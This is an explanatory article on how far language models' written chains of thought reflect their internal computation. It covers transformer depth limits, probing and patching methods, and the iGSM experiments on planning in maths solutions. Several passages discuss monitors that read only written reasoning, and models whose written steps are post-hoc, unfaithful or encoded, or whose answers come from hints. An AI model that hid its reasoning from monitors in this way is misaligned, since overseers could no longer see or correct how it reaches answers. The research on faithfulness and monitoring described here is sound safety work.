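# Hidden reasoning in language models and how far the written chain of thought shows it

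## What is hidden reasoning, and how can it differ from the written solution?

Hidden reasoning is multi-step computation that a language model carries out internally, whether or not the steps also appear in the text it writes. Models such as ChatGPT and Claude usually write intermediate steps before they answer a hard question, and researchers call those steps the chain of thought. The written steps can closely match the internal computation, but a model can also write out a solution when it already has the answer, or write down one method and use another.

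This matters because people read chains of thought to find out what a model is doing. AI developers run automated monitors that scan the text for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as promising but fragile. These monitors can catch only reasoning that the model writes down. Most of the evidence on how much of their reasoning models write down comes from mathematics, where researchers can check every line of a solution and compare it with the information encoded in the model's internal numbers at that point.

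Asking a model for its steps became common practice after Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a handful of worked examples into the prompt for the model to imitate. In one of their problems, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included worked solutions, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. They also tested on GSM8K, a heavily used set of school maths word problems with worked solutions. A similar synthetic set, iGSM, has problems whose full structure the researcher knows in advance. Wei and colleagues called the written steps a window into the model's behaviour, but added that how to fully explain the computation behind an answer was still an open question.

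Newer "reasoning models" need no worked examples, because their developers train them to write long chains of thought, largely by rewarding correct final answers. Korbak and colleagues point out that this reward affects the written steps only through the answer they lead to. It does not directly require the steps to describe how the model reached that answer.

### How a transformer writes a solution

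Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes formally. The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers that encodes the token and its place in the sequence. These lists then go through a stack of layers, each of which takes in and outputs one list per position. The list at one position after one layer is a hidden state.

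In each layer, attention brings in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position's list separately. Each adds its result to the existing list, so earlier information can remain alongside the new.

In attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value for each position from that position's current hidden state. To update position i, it multiplies the query at i with the key at each position j, which gives a score for how well they match. Softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one, and position i receives the weighted sum of the values. In a model that generates text, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions.

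After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one of these tokens. This run through the layers is called a forward pass. The software appends the new token to the text and runs the model again, so a solution of 100 tokens takes 100 passes.

At each token in this loop, the model can use its earlier computations as well as the written words, although people often assume it starts from scratch. At each layer, the newest position attends to keys and values computed from the hidden states at every earlier position, and the software keeps these keys and values in memory between passes. The hidden states can hold results the model worked out at those positions, as well as the words themselves. Suppose a question mentions 7 trays of 8 rolls, and the model computes 56 while it processes the word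 "rolls". A later position can pick up the 56 through attention even though it doesn't appear in the text.

Running the same model again on the same tokens produces the same hidden states, apart from rounding, so the stored states can be recomputed from the tokens and are not a separate memory. But the states contain results that a reader of the tokens would still have to work out.

### Why one pass allows only so many steps

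Information in a transformer moves up through the layers and forward along the text. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) states that a hidden state depends only on earlier positions of the layer below. If a result first appears at layer 10, only layers 11 and above can use it, at its own position and all later ones. A longer text gives the model more positions to compute on in parallel, but it does not increase the number of calculations that can each build on the last.

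A baker fills 7 trays with 8 rolls each, sells 20 rolls, and packs the rest into bags of 4. Finding the number of bags takes three steps: 7 × 8 = 56, 56 − 20 = 36, and 36 ÷ 4 = 9. A hypothetical 12-layer model that needs five layers for each operation would compute 56 by layer 5 and 36 by layer 10, but would run out of layers before finishing the division. Further token positions would not help, because at each one the 36 would still be available only above layer 10.

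If the model writes "36", the next pass takes in that token at the first layer and has all 12 layers available, which is enough to do the division. An ordinary transformer can get a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it out, which is why Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to working memory.

Without written steps, the number of layers limits how many calculations a transformer can do one after another. Writing T steps raises that limit to T. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can use T written steps to compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can compute, provided the size of its hidden states grows with the logarithm of the input length. One example is working out the combined effect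 of a long list of shuffles of five objects, where each shuffle acts on the result of the last. A transformer with fixed depth and precision can do this for lists of every length if it writes down the running result after each shuffle, but not in a single pass.

These theorems have limits. Kolaitis and Sengupta list results showing that if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer is still confined to the same limited class of problems. If numerical precision may grow slightly with the input, the proof that the shuffling task is impossible in one pass depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) also warns that proving that some transformer could use its steps to solve a problem does not show that training will produce such a transformer.

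*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives upper bounds on the depth of particular models, which the theorems do not provide. Depth here is the longest run of elementary operations that a model can perform between one readable token and the next. For the smallest of the Google Gemma 3 models examined, the bound is 4370 + 8·log₂T operations, where T is the number of tokens in the text, so doubling the text adds 8 operations. At the model's maximum length the bound is 4,490, and for the largest Gemma 3 model it is 11,662. An elementary operation is something like adding two numbers, and one layer uses many of them in its matrix multiplications, so thousands of operations do not amount to thousands of steps of reasoning.

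*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure with a stricter rule for what counts as readable. It estimates the depth of a standard transformer at roughly L × (4·log₂d + log₂S + 17), where L is the number of layers, d the length of a hidden state and S the number of tokens. Depth therefore grows in proportion to the number of layers, but only logarithmically with the length of a hidden state and the number of tokens. Across models with public weights, it has grown slowly in recent years.

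A looped transformer, a newer design, sends its hidden states through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Raschka explains that the Nanbeige 4.2 model runs a stack of 22 layers twice, for 44 layers of computation per token. In September 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of its Astra model. OpenAI's chief scientist replied, in a statement that Sheffield and colleagues quote, that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka adds that looping does not itself suppress the chain of thought and has the same function as extra layers. That seems right for a small, fixed number of loops, which raises the limit on how much computation a model can do before producing a token but does not remove it.

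Latent-reasoning designs feed the model's last hidden state back into the first layer in place of a written token, so each such step adds depth to the computation without producing any text.

### One problem, four relations

An ordinary transformer, at least, has to use the text it writes to do a long enough calculation. The bakery problem is short enough that a large model might well do all three operations in one pass, so we can't tell from the architecture alone how its written solution relates to its hidden computation. There are four possibilities.

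The model may use the written text to work out the answer. In that case, it computes 56 and writes it, uses the written 56 to get 36, and uses the written 36 to get 9. It has not computed the answer 9 in any form before it writes 36. If an experimenter changes the written 56 to 60 and lets the model continue, the later lines should change to 40 rolls and 10 bags.

Hidden states may instead plan the text. In that case, by the end of the question, before the model starts writing, its states already hold the outline of a solution: find the total, subtract the rolls sold, and divide by the bag size. They don't yet hold the numbers, so the model still relies on the written steps to do the arithmetic.

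A model's internal state can be useful for later words without any planning, though, so it is easy to overstate how much a model plans. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two ways a state can become useful for later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something that is irrelevant to the next token because a later token will need it. With breadcrumbs, the computation that is best for predicting the next token also happens to help with later ones. Only pre-caching is close to what people ordinarily mean by planning.

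The model may also have reached the answer before it writes the solution. In that case, its hidden states already contain the 9 when the question ends, and it writes 56, 36 and 9 because it learned in training that solutions look like that. Changing the written 56 to 60 should then leave the final answer at 9, perhaps after an awkward intermediate step.

Finally, the written solution may differ from the computation that produced the answer. Suppose the model writes 56 − 20 = 36 and 36 ÷ 4 = 9, but internally it counts in bags. The 56 rolls make 14 bags, the 20 rolls sold would have made 5, and 14 − 5 = 9. Every written line is correct, but the model didn't use those steps to get the answer. In more worrying cases, the model may have taken the 9 from a hint in the prompt or from a near-copy of the problem in its training data. It could then write 56 − 20 = 34 by mistake and still finish with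 9.

Researchers have names for some of these mismatches. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the term internalised reasoning when the model does computation while producing the chain of thought but does not express it in the tokens, and encoded reasoning when the tokens carry information beyond their normal meaning. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) describes the spurious chain, whose steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer.

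A single solution can mix several of these relations. A model might have 56 available before it starts writing, hold a plan for the order of the steps, and still need to write out the division. It is therefore often better to ask whether the model reasons in the text or internally at a particular step than to ask this about the whole solution.

In all four cases, a chain of thought could also help through extra computation, regardless of its content, because each token the model writes comes with another forward pass. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) treats this as a rival to the views that the reasoning happens in the text or in hidden states. Wang favours hidden states as the default assumption, but objects that most experiments change the text, the hidden states and the amount of computation all at once. One way to separate them is to replace the written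 steps with fixed filler tokens that carry no information.

### Faithful and post-hoc

A chain of thought is faithful if it describes the computation or causes that produced the answer. Reasoning is post-hoc if the model writes its steps after effectively settling on the answer.

Papers define post-hoc reasoning differently. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) applies the term when the model has determined its answer before the chain begins, and calls this the pre-committed answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* also includes answers that the model reaches early in the chain, and stresses that the written reasoning was unnecessary. *FaithCoT-Bench* requires the steps to be a rationalisation of a predetermined answer, which makes all post-hoc reasoning unfaithful by definition.

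A written solution can be both post-hoc and faithful, so it is better to treat the two properties separately. Suppose the model silently computes 56, then 36, then 9, and afterwards writes exactly those steps. The written solution is post-hoc because it played no part in producing the answer, and it is faithful because it accurately describes how the model got there. A reader can learn from it how the model reached its answer, but can't change that answer by correcting a written step.

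Faithfulness is different from correctness. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* describes a test in which experimenters insert a mistake into a model's written reasoning. A model that ignores the mistake and gives the right answer is probably doing what its user wants, but its chain of thought is unfaithful.

### Reading and changing hidden states

Researchers cannot tell from the text of a solution which relation holds, since the same three lines about rolls fit all four. They have to look at the hidden states to find out whether a state contains a fact and, separately, whether the model uses it. A state might contain the number 56 simply because the model computes many things about any pair of numbers it reads, most of which never affect what it writes.

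A probe tests whether a model's hidden state contains a particular fact. The researcher runs the model on thousands of problems, saves the hidden state at one layer and one position, and labels each state with the fact in question, such as whether the answer is above 10. A small classifier then learns to predict the label from the state, and the researcher tests it on new problems. Accurate predictions show that the information is present at that layer and that point in the text. The classifier is usually a simple weighted sum, because a powerful one could find the 7 and the 8 in the state and multiply them itself.

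Even a simple probe can mislead. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained probes at every loop of a small looped transformer, and they scored perfectly. Probes that read only the input, before any layer had run, also scored perfectly, so the result showed nothing about what the loops had computed. A failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent, since the information may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect. No probe, however accurate, shows that the model uses the information it finds. Wang treats probe results as only suggestive until an intervention supports them.

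Activation patching is one such intervention. The researcher runs the model on the bakery problem with 7 trays, where the answer is 9, and again with 9 trays, where it is 13. She then copies a hidden state from the 9-tray run into the same layer and position of the 7-tray run. If the output changes from 9 to 13, that state contains information that affects the answer. Patching does not show which information matters, because it copies everything in the state, including the number of trays, the total and possibly the answer. If the output does not change, the state may still matter, since the model may hold the same information at several positions and use another copy. Mixing two runs can also produce a combination of hidden states that never arises in normal use.

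Steering shifts a hidden state in one chosen direction, whereas patching replaces the state. To find a direction, a researcher might average the hidden states from problems where the model went on to subtract, average those where it went on to add, and take the difference. Adding a multiple of that difference to the state in a new problem should make subtraction more likely if the direction matters. Steering is more specific than patching, and the researcher can vary the size of the change and see whether the effect grows. But a large enough change in almost any direction will disrupt a model, so a careful experiment compares the result with the effect of random changes of the same size. Even a clean effect shows only that the direction can influence the model's behaviour, because the model may reach the same behaviour another way without steering.

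## Does a model trained on maths plan its solution before writing it?

A model that plans its solution to the bakery problem would determine the steps (multiply, subtract, divide) before writing anything. To test for such a plan, a researcher needs to know exactly which steps the answer requires and to use a model that cannot have seen the problem in training. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, met both conditions by training small models from scratch on problems that a program generated. They report that, before the model wrote its first step, a probe could identify almost perfectly which quantities the solution needed.

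This paper was the first controlled study of planning in maths solutions, and later work has both supported and weakened its findings. The behaviour it describes holds up well on problems up to the length of those in training, but less well on longer ones. Its probing results also leave doubt about how much of the plan exists before the probe is applied.

Ye and colleagues built iGSM, which can produce as many maths problems as training requires, so that they could train a new model. An existing model's training data would have come from the internet, and might have included GSM8K problems or near-copies with different numbers. GSM8K itself has only about 7,500 training problems, which is too few to train a new model.

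### How iGSM builds a problem

The program starts from a hierarchy of categories, such as habitats that contain animals and animals that contain organs. It picks a few items at each level and links some of them. Each link stands for a number, such as how many manatees live in each salt marsh. Ye and colleagues call this network the structure graph and the numbers instance parameters. The hierarchy also implies totals that no sentence states, called abstract parameters, such as the total number of organs in each manatee. To compute that total, the model must have learned which items count as organs, and no single problem contains that information.

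A second network, the dependency graph, shows which quantities are used to calculate which others. The program lets each instance parameter depend on up to four things, one of which may be a random constant. The graph has no loops, so there is always an order in which the quantities can be calculated.

The program then writes one English sentence for each instance parameter, shuffles the sentences and adds a question. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the experiment two years later, gives a short example. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut). Each estuary has 2 walruses. Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

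The solution first records the 18 ilea, then computes 3 + 18 = 21 manatees per marsh, 21 salivary glands per manatee, 21 + 18 = 16 organs per manatee and 21 × 16 = 14 organs per marsh. The last two results are correct because all arithmetic in iGSM is modulo 23, which means that numbers wrap round to 0 after 22 and 39 becomes 16. This keeps the numbers small, so a model that goes wrong has usually chosen the wrong step rather than made an error in long multiplication.

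Every training solution contains only the quantities that the answer depends on, so the walruses never appear in the solution. Each quantity is computed after the ones it depends on. Each sentence names a quantity, gives it a random letter, and then calculates it, one operation on two numbers at a time. The number of operations measures how hard the problem is, and the manatee problem has five.

iGSM has two main versions. In iGSM-med, a problem has at most 20 instance parameters. The models train on solutions of up to 15 operations and are tested on solutions of up to 23. In iGSM-hard, the limits are 28 instance parameters, 21 operations in training and 32 in tests.

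Ye and colleagues also made sure that no test problem had the same solution structure as a training problem. They reduced each solution to a template by replacing every number with zero, every quantity with its type, and the random letters with letters in order of appearance. A hash function, which turns any text into a number in a fixed but seemingly random way, then assigned each template a value from 0 to 22. Templates with values below 17 went into training and the rest into the tests. There are at least 7 billion templates for 15-operation problems in iGSM-med and 90 trillion for 21-operation problems in iGSM-hard, too many for a model with 124 million adjustable numbers to store.

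### What it takes to leave out a step

An example from Ye and colleagues shows why a short solution is evidence of planning. Suppose X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the model has to find Y. The shortest solution computes X = 5 and then Y = 7, and leaves out E because Y doesn't depend on it.

Once the model has written X = 5, it could compute either E or Y next, since both need only X. It has to choose before it does any arithmetic, because each sentence begins with the name of a quantity. If it picked at random, it would write E about half the time. To leave E out reliably, it has to work out that Y does not depend on E.

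Here the model could just look for the name in the question. In a longer problem, the quantity in the question may be many steps away from anything the model can compute at the start. The model then has to search backwards from that quantity to the ones that go into it, then to the ones that go into those, and so on. People often do this on scratch paper. The training solutions only run forwards and never show the search, so the model has to do it in its hidden states.

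A concise solution does not show when the model works out which quantities it needs. It might work them all out before it starts writing, or it might check before each sentence whether the next candidate leads to the answer. The model looks ahead in both cases, but only the first would be a plan for the whole solution. Researchers have to examine the model's internals to tell the two apart.

### How well the models did, and how concisely

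Most of the experiments used a 12-layer model the size of the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, but with a newer way of encoding word positions. A program checked every line of each solution as well as the final answer. On problems of the lengths seen in training, about 99% of solutions were correct throughout. The model also solved most problems that were longer than any it had trained on. Correct solutions averaged 0.00 unnecessary operations to two decimal places, even on the longest problems.

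Puduppully and colleagues followed the same procedure for iGSM-med and got almost the same result at 15 operations, but their model's accuracy fell much more steeply beyond that. The table shows the percentage of solutions in which both the steps and the answer were correct.

| Operations in the solution | 15 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 99.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 84.0 | 76.8 |
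| Puduppully and colleagues | 98.3 | 77.0 | 68.1 | 53.2 | 39.7 |

Training for twice as long raised the last figure only to 41.3%. Two runs of the same recipe also differed by ten points in final-answer accuracy at 23 operations, so luck in training affects the results. The models were trained on problems of at most 15 operations, and a fully correct solution of 23 is hard to produce by accident. So they did learn something that extends to longer problems, but less reliably than the original figures suggest.

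The conciseness result needs more qualification, because longer test problems give the model less to leave out. At 15 operations, the average problem states 2.66 quantities that the answer does not depend on. At 23 operations, the average is 1.35 and 60% of problems state none, so even a model that computed everything it could would write a perfectly concise solution for most of them.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on solutions that computed every quantity in the problem. On problems with 15 operations, these models computed 2.45 unnecessary quantities on average, against 0.00 for the ordinary model. This shows that the tendency to omit unnecessary quantities comes from the training data, but it does not explain how the ordinary model identifies them. A model that imitates concise solutions still has to work out which quantities a new problem requires.

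The most useful test by Puduppully and colleagues changes the question. They point out that training questions always ask for the quantity at the end of the dependency chain, on which nothing else depends. A model could therefore write short solutions by always solving for that quantity, whatever the question asked. To separate this explanation from planning, they used a method from Ye and colleagues, who had built test problems that keep the text but ask about a different, randomly chosen quantity. In the manatee problem, for example, the question might ask for the number of salivary glands, which would make the two organ totals unnecessary.

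At 20 operations, the share of correct solutions that included at least one unnecessary quantity rose from 0.4% to 3.7% when the question changed. In larger problems with more irrelevant sentences, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the extra quantities lay on the way to the end of the chain, although such quantities made up only 18–28% of those the model could have added. The model therefore tends to calculate quantities that lead towards the end of the chain, even when the question doesn't require them. Puduppully and colleagues rightly conclude that the standard test cannot distinguish conciseness from planning. But more than 90% of the correct solutions to the changed questions still had no unnecessary quantity, which would have been impossible if the model had ignored the question.

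### Six properties to look for

To find out what the model had worked out and when, Ye and colleagues defined six properties that a solver might track. The examples below come from the manatee problem, at the point where the solution has recorded only the 18 ilea.

| Property | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| nece(A) | The answer depends on A | True for organs per manatee, false for walruses |
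| dep(A, B) | A depends on B, directly or through other quantities | True for salivary glands and ilea |
| known(A) | The solution has already computed A | True for ilea only |
| value(A) | The value of A, or a "not yet computed" label | 18 for ilea, "not yet computed" for the rest |
| can_next(A) | The next sentence could compute A | True for manatees per marsh and for walruses |
| nece_next(A) | The next sentence could compute A, and the answer depends on it | True for manatees per marsh, false for walruses |

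The names are short for words such as "necessary" and "dependency". To plan in the strong sense, a model must compute `nece` before it writes the first step. The properties `known`, `value`, `can_next` and `nece_next` change as the solution proceeds, and a model could update them one sentence at a time.

### V-probing, step by step

An ordinary probe reads one fixed fact from a hidden state. But whether the answer depends on A is a different fact for each variable A, and iGSM has around 100,000 possible variable names. Ye and colleagues therefore designed a probe that takes the name as an input. They called the method V-probing (V for "variable").

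The researchers first cut the text off. For dep, they cut it at the end of the problem, before the question. For nece, they cut it at the end of the question, before the solution. For the other four properties, they cut it just before the solution begins or at the end of a solution sentence. They then append a start marker, the name of the quantity (or both names, for dep) and an end marker, and run the trained model on the result. Finally, they train a linear classifier to predict whether the property holds from the last layer's hidden state at the end marker.

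The model's own weights stay frozen throughout. The model has never seen these markers, or a bare name in this place, so the researchers let the probe learn one small adjustment to the lists of 768 numbers that enter the first layer. The adjustment has rank 8, which means that every change is a mixture of the same eight directions. This is enough to give the new markers some meaning while leaving little room for new computation.

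Even so, a classifier and an input adjustment might learn to solve the task on their own. Ye and colleagues tested this by training the same two parts on a transformer with random weights, where they would also score well if they could solve the task alone. The probes on the trained model scored clearly higher, except on the hardest problems, so most of what they detect must come from the trained weights.

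Some of the properties are also easy to guess. Always answering "no" would be right 83% of the time for dep and 92% for nece_next, so for these two the paper reports accuracy separately for cases where the right answer is "yes" and cases where it is "no".

### What the hidden states contain, and when

Before the question appears, the probe can already detect whether A depends on B. On iGSM-med, it was at least 99% accurate both when A depended on B and when it did not, for problems of every length.

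By the end of the question, the probe can also identify which quantities are necessary for the answer. On iGSM-med, its accuracy was 99.8% for problems with 15 operations, 98.7% for 20 and 94.7% for 23. On iGSM-hard, it fell from 99.6% at 21 operations to 95.5% at 32. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model already has the full list of necessary quantities before it writes anything.

The figures support that for problems of familiar length, but much less for the longest problems, where almost every quantity is necessary. If a 23-operation problem has 15 quantities, of which 1.35 on average are unnecessary, guessing "necessary" every time would score about 91%, not far below the probe's 94.7%. That accuracy is also measured per quantity. With 20 quantities and independent errors, the probe would get the whole list right in only about a third of problems.

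The changed questions are a better test for longer problems because they make more of the text irrelevant. On these questions, the nece probe scored between 93.4% and 95.9% on iGSM-med and between 89.6% and 92.0% on iGSM-hard. These scores are well short of perfect, but the probe was trained only on ordinary questions.

Putting the question before the problem helps. In that format, probe accuracy for nece on iGSM-med stayed above 99% even at 23 operations, probably because the model can start sorting the quantities as it reads them. When the question comes last, the model has only a few tokens in which to search the whole problem before it starts writing.

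The probes track the model's progress closely as it writes the solution. On problems of 20 to 23 operations, can_next was right about 99% of the time. The accuracy of nece_next in cases where the correct answer was "yes" fell from 99.3% at 15 operations to 93.4% at 23. Ye and colleagues also report high accuracy for the known and value probes.

The value result does not show whether the model does its arithmetic early, because the correct label for any quantity the solution has not reached is "not yet computed", even if the model has already worked out the number internally. The evidence for a plan therefore concerns only which quantities to compute. It does not show when large pretrained models compute the numbers themselves.

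### Dependencies that nobody asked about

Most surprisingly, when Ye and colleagues restricted the dep test to quantities that play no part in the answer, the probe was still right more than 99% of the time on iGSM-med with the question last. The model's training solutions never mention these unnecessary quantities, so the model gets no direct practice in working out what they depend on. The probe could also identify which of them the model would be able to compute next.

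Ye and colleagues call this a "level-2" skill. A "level-0" solver computes everything, a "level-1" solver computes only what is necessary, and a level-2 solver also works out how all the quantities relate before the question appears. People usually start from the question and ignore the quantities they don't need. Ye and colleagues believe this may be the first evidence of a language model learning a skill beyond those it needs to fit its training data.

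The skill may be more useful in training than that suggests. When the question comes last, the text before it doesn't show which quantity the model will have to find, and the model can do little searching afterwards. Working out all the dependencies in advance would prepare it for any question, which would be a case of pre-caching. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because when the question came first, the model could have ignored the irrelevant quantities, and the probe still found their dependencies with about 98–99% accuracy.

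### Why depth matters even with written steps

If the model uses its hidden states to search backwards from the question, the number of layers should limit how far it can search, as it limits any calculation within a single pass.

Ye and colleagues tested this with models of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 layers, adjusting the width (the length of each hidden state) to keep the sizes comparable. They write in their introduction that a model with 16 layers and a width of 576 solves harder problems than a model twice its size with 4 layers and a width of 1,920. In their list of models, the 576-wide model has 20 layers and the 16-layer model is 640 wide, but both beat the 4-layer model. On iGSM-hard problems of 32 operations with the question last, the 4-layer model solved 27.3%, the 16-layer model 88.5% and the 20-layer model 87.4%.

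Most of the benefit came from the first few extra layers. Among the smaller models, average accuracy across all the tests was 72.2% with 4 layers, 90.3% with 8 and 94.0% with 20. Extra width did not make up for having fewer layers. The larger 4-layer model averaged 68.6%, slightly worse than the smaller one.

Depth still matters even though all these models wrote out their steps. Writing out the steps means the model doesn't have to hold a long calculation in its hidden states. But the written steps contain only the forward calculation, and the model still has to choose each step within a single forward pass.

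Results from probes at different layers fit this explanation. In a 20-layer model, probes on the early layers were good at identifying necessary quantities close to the one in the question, such as those used directly to calculate it. Only probes on later layers reliably identified necessary quantities seven or eight steps away. One would expect this if the model traced the dependencies backwards as information moved up through the layers.

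Ye and colleagues caution that one layer may be able to handle several steps of the search, so a search of eight steps does not require eight layers. They also note that if the training solutions included the backward search, the model would no longer have to do all of it internally, and a shallower model might be enough.

### How much the probe itself may add

The random-weights control shows that the probe cannot work out on its own whether the answer depends on a given quantity. But the trained model might work this out only after the researchers name the quantity. When they append "Manatee's Organs", the model processes those tokens through all of its layers and can attend to the entire problem, so it could determine at that point whether the answer depends on that quantity. A high score would then show that the model can quickly classify any quantity it is given, but not that it had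 a finished list of the quantities it needed by the end of the question.

The same doubt applies to the unrequested dependencies. Training questions can be about any kind of quantity, so the model has had to learn to find what a named quantity depends on. When the probe appends A and B, the model may treat A much like a new question and check whether B is necessary for it. The input adjustment could encourage this by making the new markers act like the words of a question. The adjustment is small, but on iGSM-med the probe was trained for 100,000 steps of 256 examples each, more than 25 million in total. The published controls neither confirm nor rule out this explanation.

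Even on this reading, the model does more than react to the last written line, because to write a concise solution it must separate necessary from unnecessary quantities internally before it names one. It is unclear whether it does this once for the whole solution or again at each sentence. Researchers could test this by reading the model's internal states at the end of the question without appending a quantity's name, or by altering those states and checking whether the model then computes different quantities.

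Such an alteration would also show whether the model uses the information. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) includes this requirement in its definition of planning. The model must represent a future token at an earlier position, and that representation must influence the tokens leading up to it. Its example is a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A model that plans chooses "rabbit" first and builds the second line towards it, whereas one that improvises writes the line word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end.

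By this standard, Ye and colleagues have good evidence that the relevant information is available early, but only indirect evidence that it guides the writing. The probe's mistakes tend to match those in the written solutions, as one would expect if both had a common source, but this is a correlation. The case for planning combines this correlation with the model's behaviour. The model reliably leaves out irrelevant quantities, and a probe can identify them from the hidden states before the first step, although the text up to that point doesn't state which ones they are. It would be surprising if this information played no part in the model's choice of what to include.

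### Do large models plan in the same way?

In *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, Davis (2024) objects that Ye and colleagues draw large conclusions about language models from training and test data that are extremely unnatural. The manatee problem is an example, because people don't define the number of manatees in a marsh by the number of their intestines. A model trained only on such sentences has no chance to learn how people normally describe or solve problems.

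Ye and colleagues say they do not want to overstate how directly their findings apply to models like GPT-4. They tested GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, leading models in 2024, on a simplified version of iGSM with arithmetic modulo 5 and five worked examples. GPT-4o's accuracy was close to chance once solutions reached 11 operations. Like the small models, both sometimes computed unnecessary quantities or tried to compute a quantity before computing the values it depended on. Similar mistakes are weak evidence of a similar mechanism, since any solver that loses track of a long problem might make them.

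There is also reason to expect large models to behave differently. The small models had to plan silently because their training solutions contained no planning. A reasoning model can write "first I need the total, so let me find the number of trays", so it has less need to plan the steps before it starts writing.

Some of the findings have counterparts in larger models. In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a network of one-way links without loops, like the dependency graph in iGSM. They used logic puzzles with known proofs, GSM8K and programming problems. For each statement in a proof, they gave the model the facts and rules followed by that statement, without the rest of the proof. Linear probes then predicted how far along the proof the statement came, how far it was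 from other statements and which ones it connected to directly.

In the 14-billion-parameter model, the probes worked best in the middle layers, and statements further along the proof became readable in later layers, much as Ye and colleagues found for distant quantities. The probes did far worse when the researchers removed the surrounding facts, replaced the hidden states with simple word features or shuffled the labels. Larger models gave better results. These findings partly confirm the dep result and do not depend on an input adjustment, though here too the model might work out the relations only when it reads the appended statement.

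Zhong and colleagues also steered a 4-billion-parameter model as it wrote, shifting its hidden states in the direction that made the probes' readings match the correct proof. Among 363 continuations of attempts that had originally failed, 47 reached the right answer without steering and 73 with three rounds of it. Steering had almost no effect on attempts that had originally succeeded. This suggests that the model uses something related to the dependency structure. The gain is modest, at 7 percentage points, and the main comparison is with unsteered runs. Comparing against random changes of the same size would be a stricter test.

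Studies that look for a plan as future words find much less. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict later tokens from hidden states in ordinary text. The probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than a guess based on word frequency, at any layer of any of the three models. So hidden states do not contain a readable plan for text in general, and any plan that exists must be specific to the task.

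In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for plans during reasoning in Qwen3-32B and in a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained by reinforcement learning on 12 kinds of task, including school maths, competition maths and logic puzzles. They expected the smaller model to show the most planning because it wrote shorter and more decisive solutions. For that model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy then fell. Accuracy held up further ahead only on tasks such as counting digits, whose solutions follow a repetitive pattern.

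Xu and colleagues also tested whether the first hidden states of the chain of thought could predict its total length, as they might if the model had an outline. On most tasks the predictions were unreliable. They were good for counting digits and for finding the largest sum in a list of numbers, but in both cases the length of the solution follows the length of the input. The predictions failed for deciding whether two points lay on the same loop, where the solution's length depended on the path between them. They conclude that these models plan only a short way ahead.

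This conflicts less with the iGSM results than it appears to, because a model could identify which quantities are necessary without having settled the order of the remaining steps, the wording or the number of tokens. Xu and colleagues' probes would not detect a list of necessary quantities. Zhong and colleagues' probes would not detect one either, because every statement they tested belonged to the proof. Neither study therefore tests Ye and colleagues' central claim in a large model. Such a test would require a problem with irrelevant quantities and a probe that separates them from the necessary ones before the model starts to write.

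## Do hidden errors predict mistakes in sampled solutions?

A model's mistakes are a stricter test of whether its hidden states guide what it writes. If they do, false information in the states should lead to the same error in the text. For example, if a model calculates the number of walruses in a problem that doesn't need it, a probe should find that its hidden states represented that number as necessary before it wrote the calculation.

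Ye and colleagues tested this on their iGSM models. The probes were wrong far more often about quantities the model mishandled than about others, but many mistakes had no matching hidden error. Probes on large pretrained models also predict wrong answers better than chance, although they may partly be detecting how hard the question is.

### The test, step by step

1. Give the model 4,096 test problems and let it write one solution to each, always taking the most probable next token.
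2. Run every solution through the checking program, or parser.
3. In the correct solutions, list the quantities that the answer did not need. In the wrong ones, find the first quantity that the model should not have computed at that point.
4. Read the probe for that quantity, using only the text before the solution (for necessity) or before the faulty sentence (for whether the quantity can be computed next).
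5. Compare the probe's accuracy on these quantities with its accuracy on quantities picked at random.

iGSM solutions follow a rigid format, so a program can find the first error with certainty. Only the first error counts, because later ones may result from it.

### Needless steps

Ye and colleagues used the problems with changed questions because the models write very few needless steps on ordinary questions. For problems built with 15 operations, the necessity probe classified 93.4% of all quantities correctly. The model's correct solutions to these problems contained 332 needless quantities, and the probe labeled only 105 of them (32%) as unnecessary. It labeled the other 227 (68%) as necessary, which is consistent with the model having written them.

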